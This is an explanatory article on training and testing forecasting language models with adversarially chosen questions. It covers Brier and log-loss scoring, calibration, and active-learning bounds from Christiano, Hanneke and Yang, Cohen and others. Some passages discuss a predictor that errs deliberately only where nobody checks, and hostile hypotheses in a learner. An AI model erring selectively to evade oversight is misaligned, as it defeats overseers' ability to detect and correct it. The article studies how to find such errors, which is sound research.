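# Adversarial question generation for training and evaluating forecasting models

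## What does it mean for a forecaster to fail on a question?

Adversarial question generation is a method of training and testing models that forecast real-world events. One language model, the question writer, writes questions about the future that a second model, the target forecaster, is likely to answer badly. Developers then train the target on the outcomes of those questions, or use the questions to find where its forecasts are unreliable. The writer may be a copy of the target.

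Adversarial question generation needs a definition of a bad answer, which is harder to give in forecasting than in mathematics or programming. An incorrect sum is clearly a bad answer, but someone who gives a 20% chance of rain may have judged the weather perfectly even if it rains.

A forecasting question names an event, a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the event happened. The forecaster answers with a probability. In 2025, Polymarket, a website where people bet on such questions, listed "Israel x Iran ceasefire broken by July 11?" *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) reprints the criteria. An air, drone or missile strike by either country's forces counts if it hits the other's soil or one of its embassies or consulates before midnight on July 11. Intercepted missiles, artillery fire, cyberattacks and attacks by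 allied militias such as Hezbollah do not count. Without these rules, two people reading the same news could disagree about whether the ceasefire was broken.

Resolving a question means applying those criteria to what happened. The result is normally yes or no, which forecasters record as 1 or 0. Platforms occasionally annul a question because nobody can apply its criteria, for instance when a government shutdown stops publication of the statistic it depends on. Resolvers also make mistakes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents resolve 1,499 questions and hired an expert to redo 100 of them by hand. The expert found two wrong outcomes and two questions that the agents should have annulled.

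### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference (p − y)² between the forecast p and the outcome y. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecast of 0.8 has a log loss of −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits if the event happens and −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits if it does not.

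| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits |

The two measures differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score never exceeds 1, while log loss has no upper limit, and a forecast of exactly 0 for something that then happens gets an infinite loss. Trainers avoid this by keeping forecasts away from 0 and 1. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) clip them to between 0.001 and 0.999 in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

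Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. Someone who knows only that 29% of the questions in a set resolve yes, and who answers 29% to every question, is perfectly calibrated on that set, but their forecasts don't help distinguish the questions that will resolve yes from those that will resolve no.

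### Bad forecasts and bad luck

Suppose that, given everything the forecaster knows, the event has probability q. The forecaster says p. With probability q the Brier score will be (1 − p)², and otherwise it will be p². The average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, rearranges to

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the irreducible uncertainty, which no forecast can change because the term does not contain p. The second term is the correctable error, which falls to zero when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting the probability it believes. Log loss is also proper, and it splits the same way, into the entropy of the event plus a penalty for the distance between q and p.

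The perfect forecast for a fair coin landing heads is 0.5, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every toss. A forecaster who says 0.8 has an expected score of 0.34, of which 0.25 comes from the coin's randomness and 0.09 from the forecaster's error. But when the coin lands heads, as it does half the time, they score 0.04 and beat the perfect forecast. So a score on one question does not prove whether the forecaster's judgement was good or bad.

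"Irreducible" always means irreducible for someone with the same information. A person who has seen the coin land faces no uncertainty at all. This matters for modern forecasting systems, which search the news before they answer, because they can go wrong in two places. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, split the expected loss above the best possible forecast accordingly. Their "information gap" is the loss from failing to find evidence that was available, and their "reporting gap" is the loss from misjudging the evidence found. After training a forecaster that does its own searching, they handed frozen sets of its articles to different models to see where the improvement lay. Better articles lowered the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. Better judgement of the same articles lowered it by about 0.06. (Their version of the score adds up the squared errors over all the answer options,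 so it runs higher than the one above.)

The ceasefire question shows how hard it can be to separate the two gaps. Levy collected a news summary and the market price for it in October 2025, when traders put the probability at 0.6%. Another language model had written the summary, which misreported events and implied that the ceasefire had collapsed within hours. A forecaster that Levy had trained read the summary and answered 100%. If the traders were right, nearly all of that answer's expected Brier score of 0.99 was avoidable. How much of the error comes from the forecaster and how much from the summary depends on what one counts as the forecaster's information.

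A workable definition of failure therefore has to compare the target's expected loss with that of a reference forecaster. The target fails on a question when its expected loss exceeds the reference's by more than a set margin. The reference can be any forecaster good enough to serve as a standard, such as a stronger model, a panel of experts, or a market price. The comparison goes back to Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. That essay discusses how a predictor might choose its own training questions, and it measures the predictor against an imagined rival called "GoodEnough".

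Suppose the margin is 0.05 on the Brier score and the reference correctly gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads. A forecast of 0.8 fails however the coin lands, because its expected score is 0.09 worse than the reference's. A forecast of 0.6 is only 0.01 worse, so it passes even when the coin comes up tails and it scores 0.36.

Nobody observes q, so we can't measure correctable error directly. Over many questions, though, the luck mostly averages out, and we can estimate a lower bound on the average correctable error by comparing forecasters. Bosse and colleagues gave the same research notes to two models, and GPT-5 averaged a Brier score of 0.149 while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134. Reading the notes better lowered the score by 0.015 per question, so GPT-5's correctable error was, on average, probably at least that large. The figures don't show how much of the remaining 0.134 an even better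 forecaster could remove. For a single question we don't have even this lower bound, and finding substitutes for it is a separate research problem.

### How forecasters learn from outcomes

Developers now train forecasters mainly by reinforcement learning. They take a question whose outcome they already know and show the model only news from before a cutoff date. The model reasons to a probability several times, eight per question in the experiments of Turtel and colleagues, and a scoring rule grades each forecast against the outcome. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat reasoning that scored above the average for that question and less likely to repeat the rest.

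Suppose a model makes four forecasts of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, with an average of 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the last two forecasts beat the average, 0.9 by the most, and the update pushes the model towards 0.9. The update would be the same if the event were a coin toss, for which the right forecast is 0.5. Only training on other questions, where the coin landed the other way, can correct that error.

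This works given enough questions. Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions drawn from news events. Its Brier score on 965 new questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165. Always answering with the overall frequency of yes would have scored about 0.204. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, roughly halved. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, reports a similar result from the forecasting company Mantic, which trained the same model on around 10,000 questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's.

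The supply of labels limits all of this, because each question yields only one outcome, a single draw from the probability that the forecaster is trying to estimate. Bosse and colleagues give the example of telling a correct forecast of 70% from an incorrect one of 60%. The expected Brier scores differ by 0.01, but the difference on any one question is either 0.07 in favour of the better forecast or 0.13 against it. These figures imply that it takes about 340 independent questions for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero. Real events can't be repeated to collect more outcomes. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list the scarcity of similar events and the noise in outcomes among the main obstacles to training.

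Levy measured how much the noise harms training in an artificial setting, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treating each answer as a percentage. One small model trained on the true numbers. Another trained on coin flips weighted by those percentages, with each result recorded as 0 or 100. After 512 examples, the first got about 75% of the problems right and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for formatting its answers properly, got 67.5%, so training on the coin flips did slightly worse than training with no information about the answers. In an October 2026 note, Levy says that the training method divided rewards by their spread within each group, which other researchers have since shown to harm calibration, and that this weakens the results for outcome-based training. Turtel and colleagues and Mantic both omitted that step and used many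 more questions, so Levy's experiment is best read as evidence of the risk of training on a small number of noisy labels.

Outcomes also arrive late. A question about an event two months away gives no training signal for two months, a delay that "makes training impractical" (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast-Dojo*). The usual workaround is to use events that took place after the model's own training data ends, so that the trainers know the outcomes but the model does not. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in detail. But the period between the end of the training data and the present is limited, and it starts later for each newer model.

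### The question writer and the target forecaster

When labels are this scarce, the choice of questions matters a great deal. If the target already gives the right probability, each outcome moves its forecast up or down by chance, and over many such questions these updates cancel. On questions where the target fails, the updates tend to move it towards the better forecast, so it would learn more from each outcome if a question writer could reliably find such questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting system that uses the forecaster's observed weaknesses to shape the next round of questions.

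The question writer's reward has to follow the definition of failure closely. If the writer were rewarded simply for a high Brier score from the target, it could do well by asking about coin tosses. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on a coin toss, compared with an average of less than 0.05 on events with a probability of 95%. The writer would fill the training set with questions from which the target can learn nothing.

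The contest can also be used in testing, to find kinds of question on which the target's forecasts are systematically off before anyone relies on them. Bosse and colleagues noticed a possible example while reading their results. Questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve no. Their models gave average probabilities of 37% to 42% on a question set in which 29% of the events happened. They did not check whether questions of this type account for part of that overestimate. A question writer could check by writing many more of them and comparing the target with a reference.

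Researchers on time-series models use the word "adversarial" for a different kind of attack. These models predict future values from past ones, such as hourly electricity demand. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, describe the standard attack, which changes the past values by small amounts, within a fixed limit, to make the forecast error as large as possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, found that tiny changes of this sort could turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The attacker changes the past data but not the real future, so the experiment measures how well a model copes with tampered data. A question writer instead picks a genuine question that an ordinary user might have asked, without altering any data, and any correctable error the question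 exposes was already there.

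## How fast could a predictor improve by writing the questions it will get wrong?

A predictor should learn more per label from a question writer that finds its mistakes than from questions chosen at random. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this a mathematical problem in the Arbital essay that introduced GoodEnough, asking how many labels a learner needs if it can choose its own questions. The essay is undated, but GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, lists his companion post under January 3, 2016.

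Christiano's predictor predicts how a person would answer a question, rather than how world events will turn out, so that a machine can answer in the person's place. Each label is the person's real answer, which takes up their time, while a forecasting label requires waiting for the event, so labels are scarce in both cases. Much of the arithmetic is the same, although events are often noisier than a person's answers.

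### Good days and bad days

Suppose a system answers N = 100,000 questions a day, drawn from the same distribution every day. A person has time to answer one of them, and that answer is the day's only label. A day is bad if even one of the 100,000 predictions is unacceptable, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible.

Christiano assumes that GoodEnough's predictions are always acceptable, and that another predictor's are too if its expected total log loss over the day is less than 1 bit above GoodEnough's. He also assumes that the learner, which he calls Predict, learns efficiently, meaning that its total log loss on any sequence of training questions is at most R = 10 bits above GoodEnough's.

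That second assumption lets Predict do worse than GoodEnough by at most ten bits in total, such as one bit on each of ten training questions or a tenth of a bit on each of a hundred. Only questions that the person answers count toward this total, so Predict can repeat the same mistake every day on a question that nobody checks.

If the trainers pick each day's question at random, Predict could have up to 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years of them. On a bad day, its expected loss over the 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit above GoodEnough's, so a randomly chosen question uses up at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average, and the budget is 10 bits. This is Christiano's figure of N·R. He wants a bound that doesn't depend on N, and would be very happy with 2^R, which is 1,024 days here.

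The 10-bit budget is optimistic. Christiano suggests modelling Predict as a Solomonoff inductor, a theoretical predictor that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Its budget is roughly the length in bits of the program for GoodEnough, and a program that imitates a person would be far longer than 10 bits. A budget that small makes sense only if earlier training has already brought Predict close to GoodEnough. Christiano accepts such an idealised predictor because a method that worked for very powerful predictors would at least rule out a proof that the problem is impossible for realistic ones.

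### Letting the predictor write the questions

Christiano proposes having Predict write questions that it will answer poorly. He is willing to assume that GoodEnough would do this well, meaning that it could accurately identify which questions Predict will get wrong.

If Predict answers its own question poorly, training progresses quickly. Each answer that loses a bit or more uses up a large part of the budget, so there can be at most ten such answers. If Predict answers well but would have failed on some other question, training still progresses, according to the essay, but may be exponentially slower. This slowdown is the source of the 2^R.

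The essay doesn't give the derivation, but the budget suggests one. If Predict's log loss is never more than 10 bits above GoodEnough's, Predict must give every outcome at least 1/1,024 of the probability that GoodEnough gives it. Suppose that writing a question counts as one of these predictions, and that GoodEnough would be certain to name a particular failing question. Predict then names it with a probability of at least 1/1,024, so the trainers wait at most 1,024 days on average. If each answer uses up one bit of the budget, 9 bits are left after the first and the next wait averages at most 512 days, then 256, and so on, for a total of at most 2,046 days. Adding one bit to the budget roughly doubles the total.

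Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than min(2^R, N) bad days, but the essay gives no proof. He has in mind a set of equally likely models, each of which makes a single odd prediction of its own.

### A worked example

The following example builds on a simplified version of his setup. The system receives the same 100,000 yes-or-no questions every day, and the person always gives the same answers. Predict has 1,024 hypotheses about the person and assigns them equal probability. One hypothesis is right about every question and serves as GoodEnough. Each of the other 1,023 is wrong about exactly one question, and no two are wrong about the same one.

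On the first day, 1,023 of the 1,024 hypotheses give the right answer to any disputed question, so Predict gives that answer a probability of 99.9%. Its log loss on each question is log₂(1024/1023), or 0.0014 bits, which is too small to call a failure. But the losses on all 1,023 disputed questions add up to 1.44 bits, which is over the limit. If Predict samples each answer from its probabilities, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong that day.

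The trainers now put a disputed question to the person, whose answer eliminates one wrong hypothesis. With m wrong hypotheses left, the day's excess loss is

m · log₂((m + 1)/m) bits.

| Day | Wrong hypotheses left | Predict's probability for the right answer to a disputed question | Loss on the question asked | Excess loss for the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 99.9% | 0.0014 bits | 1.44 bits |
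| 513 | 511 | 99.8% | 0.0028 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 897 | 127 | 99.2% | 0.011 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 1,009 | 15 | 93.8% | 0.093 bits | 1.40 bits |
| 1,021 | 3 | 75% | 0.42 bits | 1.25 bits |
| 1,023 | 1 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The day's excess is at least 1 bit while any wrong hypothesis remains, so 1,023 days pass without a guarantee. The losses on the questions asked total exactly 10 bits, the whole budget. Predict uses up the first bit over 512 days, the second over 256, and so on, until it uses up the last in a single day.

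Choosing questions at random is much slower because all the hypotheses agree on most questions. The first elimination takes 98 days on average, the last takes 100,000, and the whole process takes about 751,000. Asking only disputed questions is more than 700 times faster, but still takes almost three years. Since the questions never change in this example, the trainers could also work through the whole list in at most 100,000 days, which is why the floor is capped at N. With a budget of 17 bits or more, 2^R is larger than 100,000 and the cap applies.

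Now suppose a shopper buys a coat whenever the price is below some limit, and each hypothesis is one of 1,024 possible limits. Asking about a price in the middle of the remaining limits eliminates half of them, whichever answer the shopper gives. Predict gives each answer 50%, loses 1 bit per question, and finds the limit after 10 questions. The number of hypotheses and the budget are the same as before, but the process is a hundred times faster because every question divides the hypotheses evenly.

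A compound question could do the same in the slow example. The trainers could ask whether the person would answer any of 512 listed questions differently from Predict's favoured answer, and a "no" would eliminate 512 hypotheses. But the person would have to think through all 512 questions to answer "no", so this saves no work.

In the slow example, Predict could be right from the first day by giving the majority's answer to every question. The 1,023 days measure how long the trainers wait for a guarantee, and the system need not make any mistakes in that time. A comment under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post, describes a version in which following the majority is unsafe. There are N hypotheses and N decisions. On one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all the wrong hypotheses favor the same catastrophic action and only the true one differs.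 On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the rest, which favor the correct action. The learner always sees one hypothesis against all the others and can't tell whether that one is true, so it has to ask the person about every decision.

Hanneke and Yang (2014) had already studied the difference between the two kinds of example in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, which defined the "star number" of a set of hypotheses. This is the size of the largest collection of questions for which some hypothesis can serve as a centre, meaning that for each question another hypothesis disagrees with the centre on that question and no other in the collection. The star number is 1,023 for the slow example. For price limits it is only 2, because a hypothesis that is wrong about a price far from the true limit is also wrong about every price in between.

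Hanneke and Yang proved that a learner with noise-free labels needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of min(s, 1/ε) labels, where s is the star number and ε is the allowed error rate. If the system may make at most one error in 100,000, 1/ε equals N, and the formula has the same form as Christiano's floor. Their theorem is about the number of labels rather than bad days and leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't settle his conjecture exactly. But it does show that a learner whose hypotheses have so many separate errors can't avoid needing roughly that many labels by choosing its own questions.

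Small changes to the hypotheses can greatly change the star number. If the shopper also distrusts cheap coats and buys only between a lower and an upper limit, the star number becomes infinite, because a very narrow range can contain one price and miss all the others. If the range must cover at least a tenth of the price scale, the star number falls to between 20 and 22.

### Why a neural network makes this harder

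When Predict keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, Christiano's solution is for the trainers to ask the question on which the hypotheses disagree most each day. If at least one hypothesis in a thousand is as good as GoodEnough, this guarantees at most about 1,000 bad days, which matches the 2^R figure.

A neural network has no such list. When it outputs a probability of 99.9%, the trainers cannot tell where the remaining 0.1% comes from. One hypothesis in a thousand might predict a different answer, so the person's answer will rule out at least one hypothesis. Or the network might be using a single hypothesis under which the person gives an unusual answer once in a thousand times, so the answer teaches it almost nothing. Christiano calls such a predictor "opaque". He adds that none of the usual guides for choosing training questions seems to work in the worst case, and that there is no clear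 way to use Predict to estimate the gap between itself and GoodEnough.

Other approaches also need hypotheses to compare. The scheme in Jessica Taylor's post *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* needs several predictors, because it consults a person when predictors with good records disagree. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* discusses such methods and says that guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. A large language model is much more complicated than either.

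Christiano also requires a solution to work when Predict's errors are adversarial. He worries that a very powerful predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that its data come from a simulation run by someone who wants to influence its answers. Predictions based on this hypothesis could be perfect on almost everything and wrong only at a few carefully chosen moments. Good average performance would not protect against these errors, because they would come where nobody was checking.

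The worst case can be useful to developers of forecasting models even if they doubt this story. An error confined to one question in 100,000 is equally hard to find whether it was planned or accidental. But a planner would produce many such errors, while accidental errors are more likely to have common causes and to show up on many questions at once.

### When answers depend on other answers

The problem becomes harder when some of the system's answers are computed from others. Christiano's example is counting primes with 100 binary digits. To find how many begin with 10, someone can ask the system how many begin with 100 and how many begin with 101, then add the two answers. Each of those questions splits the same way, so there is one question for every string of up to 100 digits, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ in all.

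Suppose Predict gives an absurdly large number for primes beginning with 100100. If it can also predict that it will give this answer, the error spreads. Asked about 10010, it predicts what the person would say after adding up the system's own answers, including the absurd one, so its prediction for 10010 is also too large. The same happens at 1001, 100, 10 and 1, and finally at the original question of how many 100-digit primes there are. A predictor that was worse at predicting its own answers might have made the mistake on only one string.

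With this many questions, a bound of N·R days is useless. Starting at the top and choosing digits at random would reach the string 100100 once in 64 attempts on average, but a particular 100-digit string only once in 2¹⁰⁰. The discussion under *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* describes a better search. If two predictors disagree about the original question, the search checks whether they disagree about what the person would do with it. If they don't, they must disagree about the answer to one of the sub-questions, so the search moves to that sub-question and repeats the check. It descends at most 100 levels of the tree.

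This method finds only disagreements that reach the top of the tree, and it needs at least two predictors to compare, so it can't be used on a single opaque predictor. Christiano found that case harder even to state well. He thought that if it proved impossible, it would be a real challenge to his wider plan of building complex answers out of simpler predicted ones.

Forecasts can have this structure too. A model might estimate a party's chance of winning a majority by first forecasting every seat. An error about one marginal seat would then affect the national forecast, and a question writer that tested only national forecasts would find it hard to trace the error to that seat.

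### Later bounds

The essay invited impossibility results, or positive results under extra assumptions. Researchers have since proved some of each for related problems.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that acts in a person's place and can ask the person to take over. The learner ranks models of the person by how well they have predicted so far and uses only the top few. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. When the models assign different probabilities, the lowest ones add up to less than 100%, and the learner asks the person to take over the rest of the time. For example, if one model gives two actions 90% and 10% and another gives them 60% and 40%, the learner takes the first action 60% of the time, takes the second 10% of the time, and asks the person 30% of the time.

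Their main bound on the number of requests is

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Here A is the number of possible actions, w is the weight the learner initially gave the true model, and α sets how unlikely a model must become before the learner ignores it. Since the sum is finite however long the learner runs, the requests must become rare, though they may never stop. The learner must also set α below w for its other guarantees to hold, so the bound grows as the fourth power of 1/w. With 1,024 equally likely models, 1/w is 1,024 and its fourth power is about a trillion.

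Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which an imitator with about half a million models chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and in 20 runs no client left. For the settings they used, the theorem's limit is above 10⁴². The simulation shows that a worst-case bound can be very far from what happens, but it had only three clients with simple tastes, so it is weak evidence about harder tasks.

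Their explanation of the difference matches the two examples above. If the wrong models each make their mistake at a different time, the learner eliminates them one by one, and the true model's weight hardly rises. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the true model's weight. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen argued that learning should at least begin in this faster way. If a learner's first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the leading wrong models would have predicted some other text. Learning would slow only once the surviving models could all predict correctly and erred on purpose at different times.

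In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a bound with a term for each of the two phases. Let δ be the least prior weight that the true hypothesis could have, and ε the most that all the hostile hypotheses could have together. For each yes-or-no decision, the learner compares the weight behind each answer. It accepts an answer if all the hypotheses agree on it, or if it leads by more than ε, because the hostile hypotheses cannot have produced a lead that large. Otherwise it asks the person. While the surviving weight is large, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the learner asks, so each answer removes about half of that weight. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis. The learner asks at most about log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions.

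Suppose only 16 of the 1,023 wrong hypotheses in the slow example are hostile, and the others are harmless when no hostile hypothesis sways the vote. Then ε is 16/1,024 and δ is 1/1,024, so the learner needs at most about 6 + 16 = 22 questions instead of 1,023. The saving depends entirely on the weight of the hostile hypotheses relative to the true one. One respondent to Kosoy accepted the argument for people who always answer in the same way, but guessed that the number of questions would rise to around (ε/δ)², or 256 here, when their answers are partly random. The respondent also gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more for a realistic predictor, and added that efficient learning algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so having to run all the rivals could multiply the computation for each answer by ε/δ.

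*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the clearest impossibility result. An agent faces a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor. Its score is the probability of getting through the whole series without an irreparable mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that an agent which asks less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe and advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. However, if the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, their algorithm's added risk and rate of asking both fall towards zero over time.

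The agent in that work cannot choose which situations it meets, and this matters a great deal in the example of the coat prices. If the shopper's limit can be any number, an adversary who picks the prices can always choose one for which the learner doesn't yet know the answer, so the learner can go on making mistakes forever. Plaut and colleagues give cut-offs of this kind as an example of a simple class that defeats a learner facing a fully adversarial sequence. If the learner picks the prices instead, those same questions are the most useful ones to ask, because each can halve the range in which the limit might lie.

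None of these results solves Christiano's original problem, because an opaque predictor doesn't provide the inputs that the algorithms need. The algorithms from Cohen and colleagues and from Kosoy must be given an explicit list of hypotheses, and the one from Plaut and colleagues must be given the class of policies that the mentor might follow.

### From a person's answers to real events

The argument for N·R applies almost unchanged to forecasts of events, because it uses only expected log loss and doesn't assume that the answers are predictable. The worked example does assume this, so one answer was enough to eliminate a hypothesis, whereas a single event rarely rules one out. If the right probability is 70% and the target predicts 60%, its expected log loss is only 0.031 bits above the best possible. A 10-bit budget would allow about 320 such mistakes.

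Hanneke and Yang also studied noisy labels, where the less likely answer to any question comes up at most a fraction β of the time. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of labels both contain the factor 1/(1 − 2β)². This factor is about 1.6 for events with a probability of 90% (β = 0.1) and 25 for events with a probability of 60% (β = 0.4). The bounds cover only the labels needed to learn which outcome is more likely, whereas a forecaster also has to learn how likely it is.

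In another of their noise models, which limits how many questions can be close to 50–50, the star number disappears from the bounds once the noise is heavy enough, because averaging out the noise then takes more labels than finding the disputed questions. Asymptotically, choosing questions still always needs fewer labels than random choice in this model, but the learner has to choose differently. Their algorithm estimates how noisy each label is, so that it doesn't waste requests on questions that are close to 50–50.

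Two of Christiano's other assumptions fit forecasting badly. He assumes that questions come from a fixed distribution, but the news changes what people ask and which answers are right. He also assumes that the learner receives each day's answer before choosing the next question. A forecaster asking about events two months away would have to choose about 60 daily questions before the first answer arrived, so it could not search by repeated halving as in the shopper example.

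But a forecaster's errors may overlap much more than those in the slow example. Suppose a target overestimates the chance that institutions will carry out their announced plans, as the models of Bosse and colleagues may have done, and that 1,000 of its 100,000 questions are about such plans. The outcome of each of these questions would help correct the forecasts for all 1,000. Choosing one question a day at random would select one of them about every 100 days, while a question writer that had noticed the pattern could ask one every day.

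## How can a correctable error be told from bad luck?

A question writer meant to find the target's errors must be able to recognise them. In the Arbital essay, Christiano saw no clear way for Predict to estimate how far it falls short of GoodEnough.

Forecasters also can't detect their own correctable error. Suppose the target gives an event 90% when the right probability is 70%. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.21 is irreducible uncertainty and 0.04 is correctable error. If we ask the target what score it expects, it will calculate from its own 90% and answer 0.09, with no correctable error. A forecaster that knew it was 20 points too high would have said 70%. Language models are less consistent, and one may lower its forecast when told to look again. But then we should judge the second forecast, and the model can't detect the error left in that one either.

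Outcomes come from outside the target, so the obvious next idea is to wait and collect the forecasts that missed.

### Training on the misses

Suppose the target gives a 90% probability to each of 1,000 events and is perfectly calibrated, so 900 happen and 100 don't. The 100 misses look like failures because each gets a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.01 for each of the others, but there is no error in them to correct.

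A trainer who includes each miss five times now has 900 examples of yes and 500 of no. The forecast with the lowest average loss on that set is 900/1,400, or about 64%. The target learns to say 64% about events that happen 90% of the time, and its expected Brier score rises from 0.09 to

0.09 + (0.90 − 0.643)² ≈ 0.156.

Training on nothing but the misses would push the forecast towards zero and the expected score towards 0.9.

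People make the same mistake when they judge human forecasters. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people in 2009. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to show that when people check forecasts only after a disaster, someone who always predicts calamity will look best.

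Their simulation shows how strong the effect is. Each of 10,000 observations is the sum of a part that a perfect forecaster knows and a larger part that is noise. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast. A third forecaster knows nothing about the individual case and always predicts the overall average.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all observations | Mean squared error, largest 5% |
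|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores ten times worse than the perfect forecaster overall, but better on the largest 5% of observations. A question writer rewarded for the target's worst results would likewise evaluate the target on cases selected partly by their outcomes.

The safe procedure is to group forecasts by predicted value. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, because any sensible forecast of average sales is above zero. If a small luxury dealer sells ten cars in a day, the forecast was probably too low, and if a supermarket sells ten bottles of orange juice, the forecast was probably too high, even if both forecasts were as good as possible. But among all the items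 with a forecast of ten, average sales should be about ten. Likewise, about 90% of the events forecast at 90% should happen, whereas the average forecast for events that did happen will be below 100% for any honest forecaster.

The trainer can still use misses to choose which kinds of question to test. Suppose many of the 100 misses concern announced plans by large institutions. The trainer can define that category by features known before the outcomes, write 100 new questions in it, and train on every outcome, including the hits. If 90% was the right probability, about 90 of the new events will happen and training will leave the forecast near 90%. If the right probability was 70%, about 70 will happen and training will move the forecast towards 70%.

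The questions have to be new because the worst-looking category looks bad partly by chance. If the 1,000 calibrated forecasts are divided into 50 categories of 20, each category should contain two misses on average, but about two of the 50 will have five or more by luck alone. Reusing those outcomes would train the target to give lower probabilities for no reason, while 20 new questions in the same category should again contain two misses on average. It must also be possible to assign questions to the category before their outcomes are known. "Projects that ran into unexpected trouble" fails this requirement because it selects on the outcome.

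### The gap to a reference forecaster

A reference forecaster gives the trainer something to compare with before the event resolves. If the target says p, the reference says r and the right probability is q, the target's expected Brier score exceeds the reference's by

(p − q)² − (r − q)² = (p − r)(p + r − 2q).

This gap is positive exactly when q is closer to r than to p. If the reference is correct, the gap is (p − r)², or 0.04 for a target at 90% and a reference at 70%. If the target's 90% is correct instead, the two forecasts are just as far apart, but the error is in the reference. The distance between them is therefore evidence of the target's error only to the extent that the reference is reliable.

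A market price is a natural reference, but it exists only for questions people have traded on, which excludes newly generated ones. A panel of human forecasters can answer any question, but needs time to do so. Both the price and the panel's forecasts may also reflect information that the target doesn't have.

The easiest reference to obtain is a second forecast from the target model, made with more evidence. A gap between the two forecasts doesn't by itself show an error, because good forecasts should change when new evidence arrives. Suppose a model correctly says 50%, then reads an article that moves it, again correctly, to 20% or 80% with equal chances. Its expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The 0.09 improvement comes entirely from the new information, and training can produce it only if the model could have found the article itself. An average shift in one direction is stronger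 evidence of a correctable error. If extra evidence lowers the average forecast in some category from 40% to 30%, and the later forecasts are calibrated, the earlier ones were too high on average.

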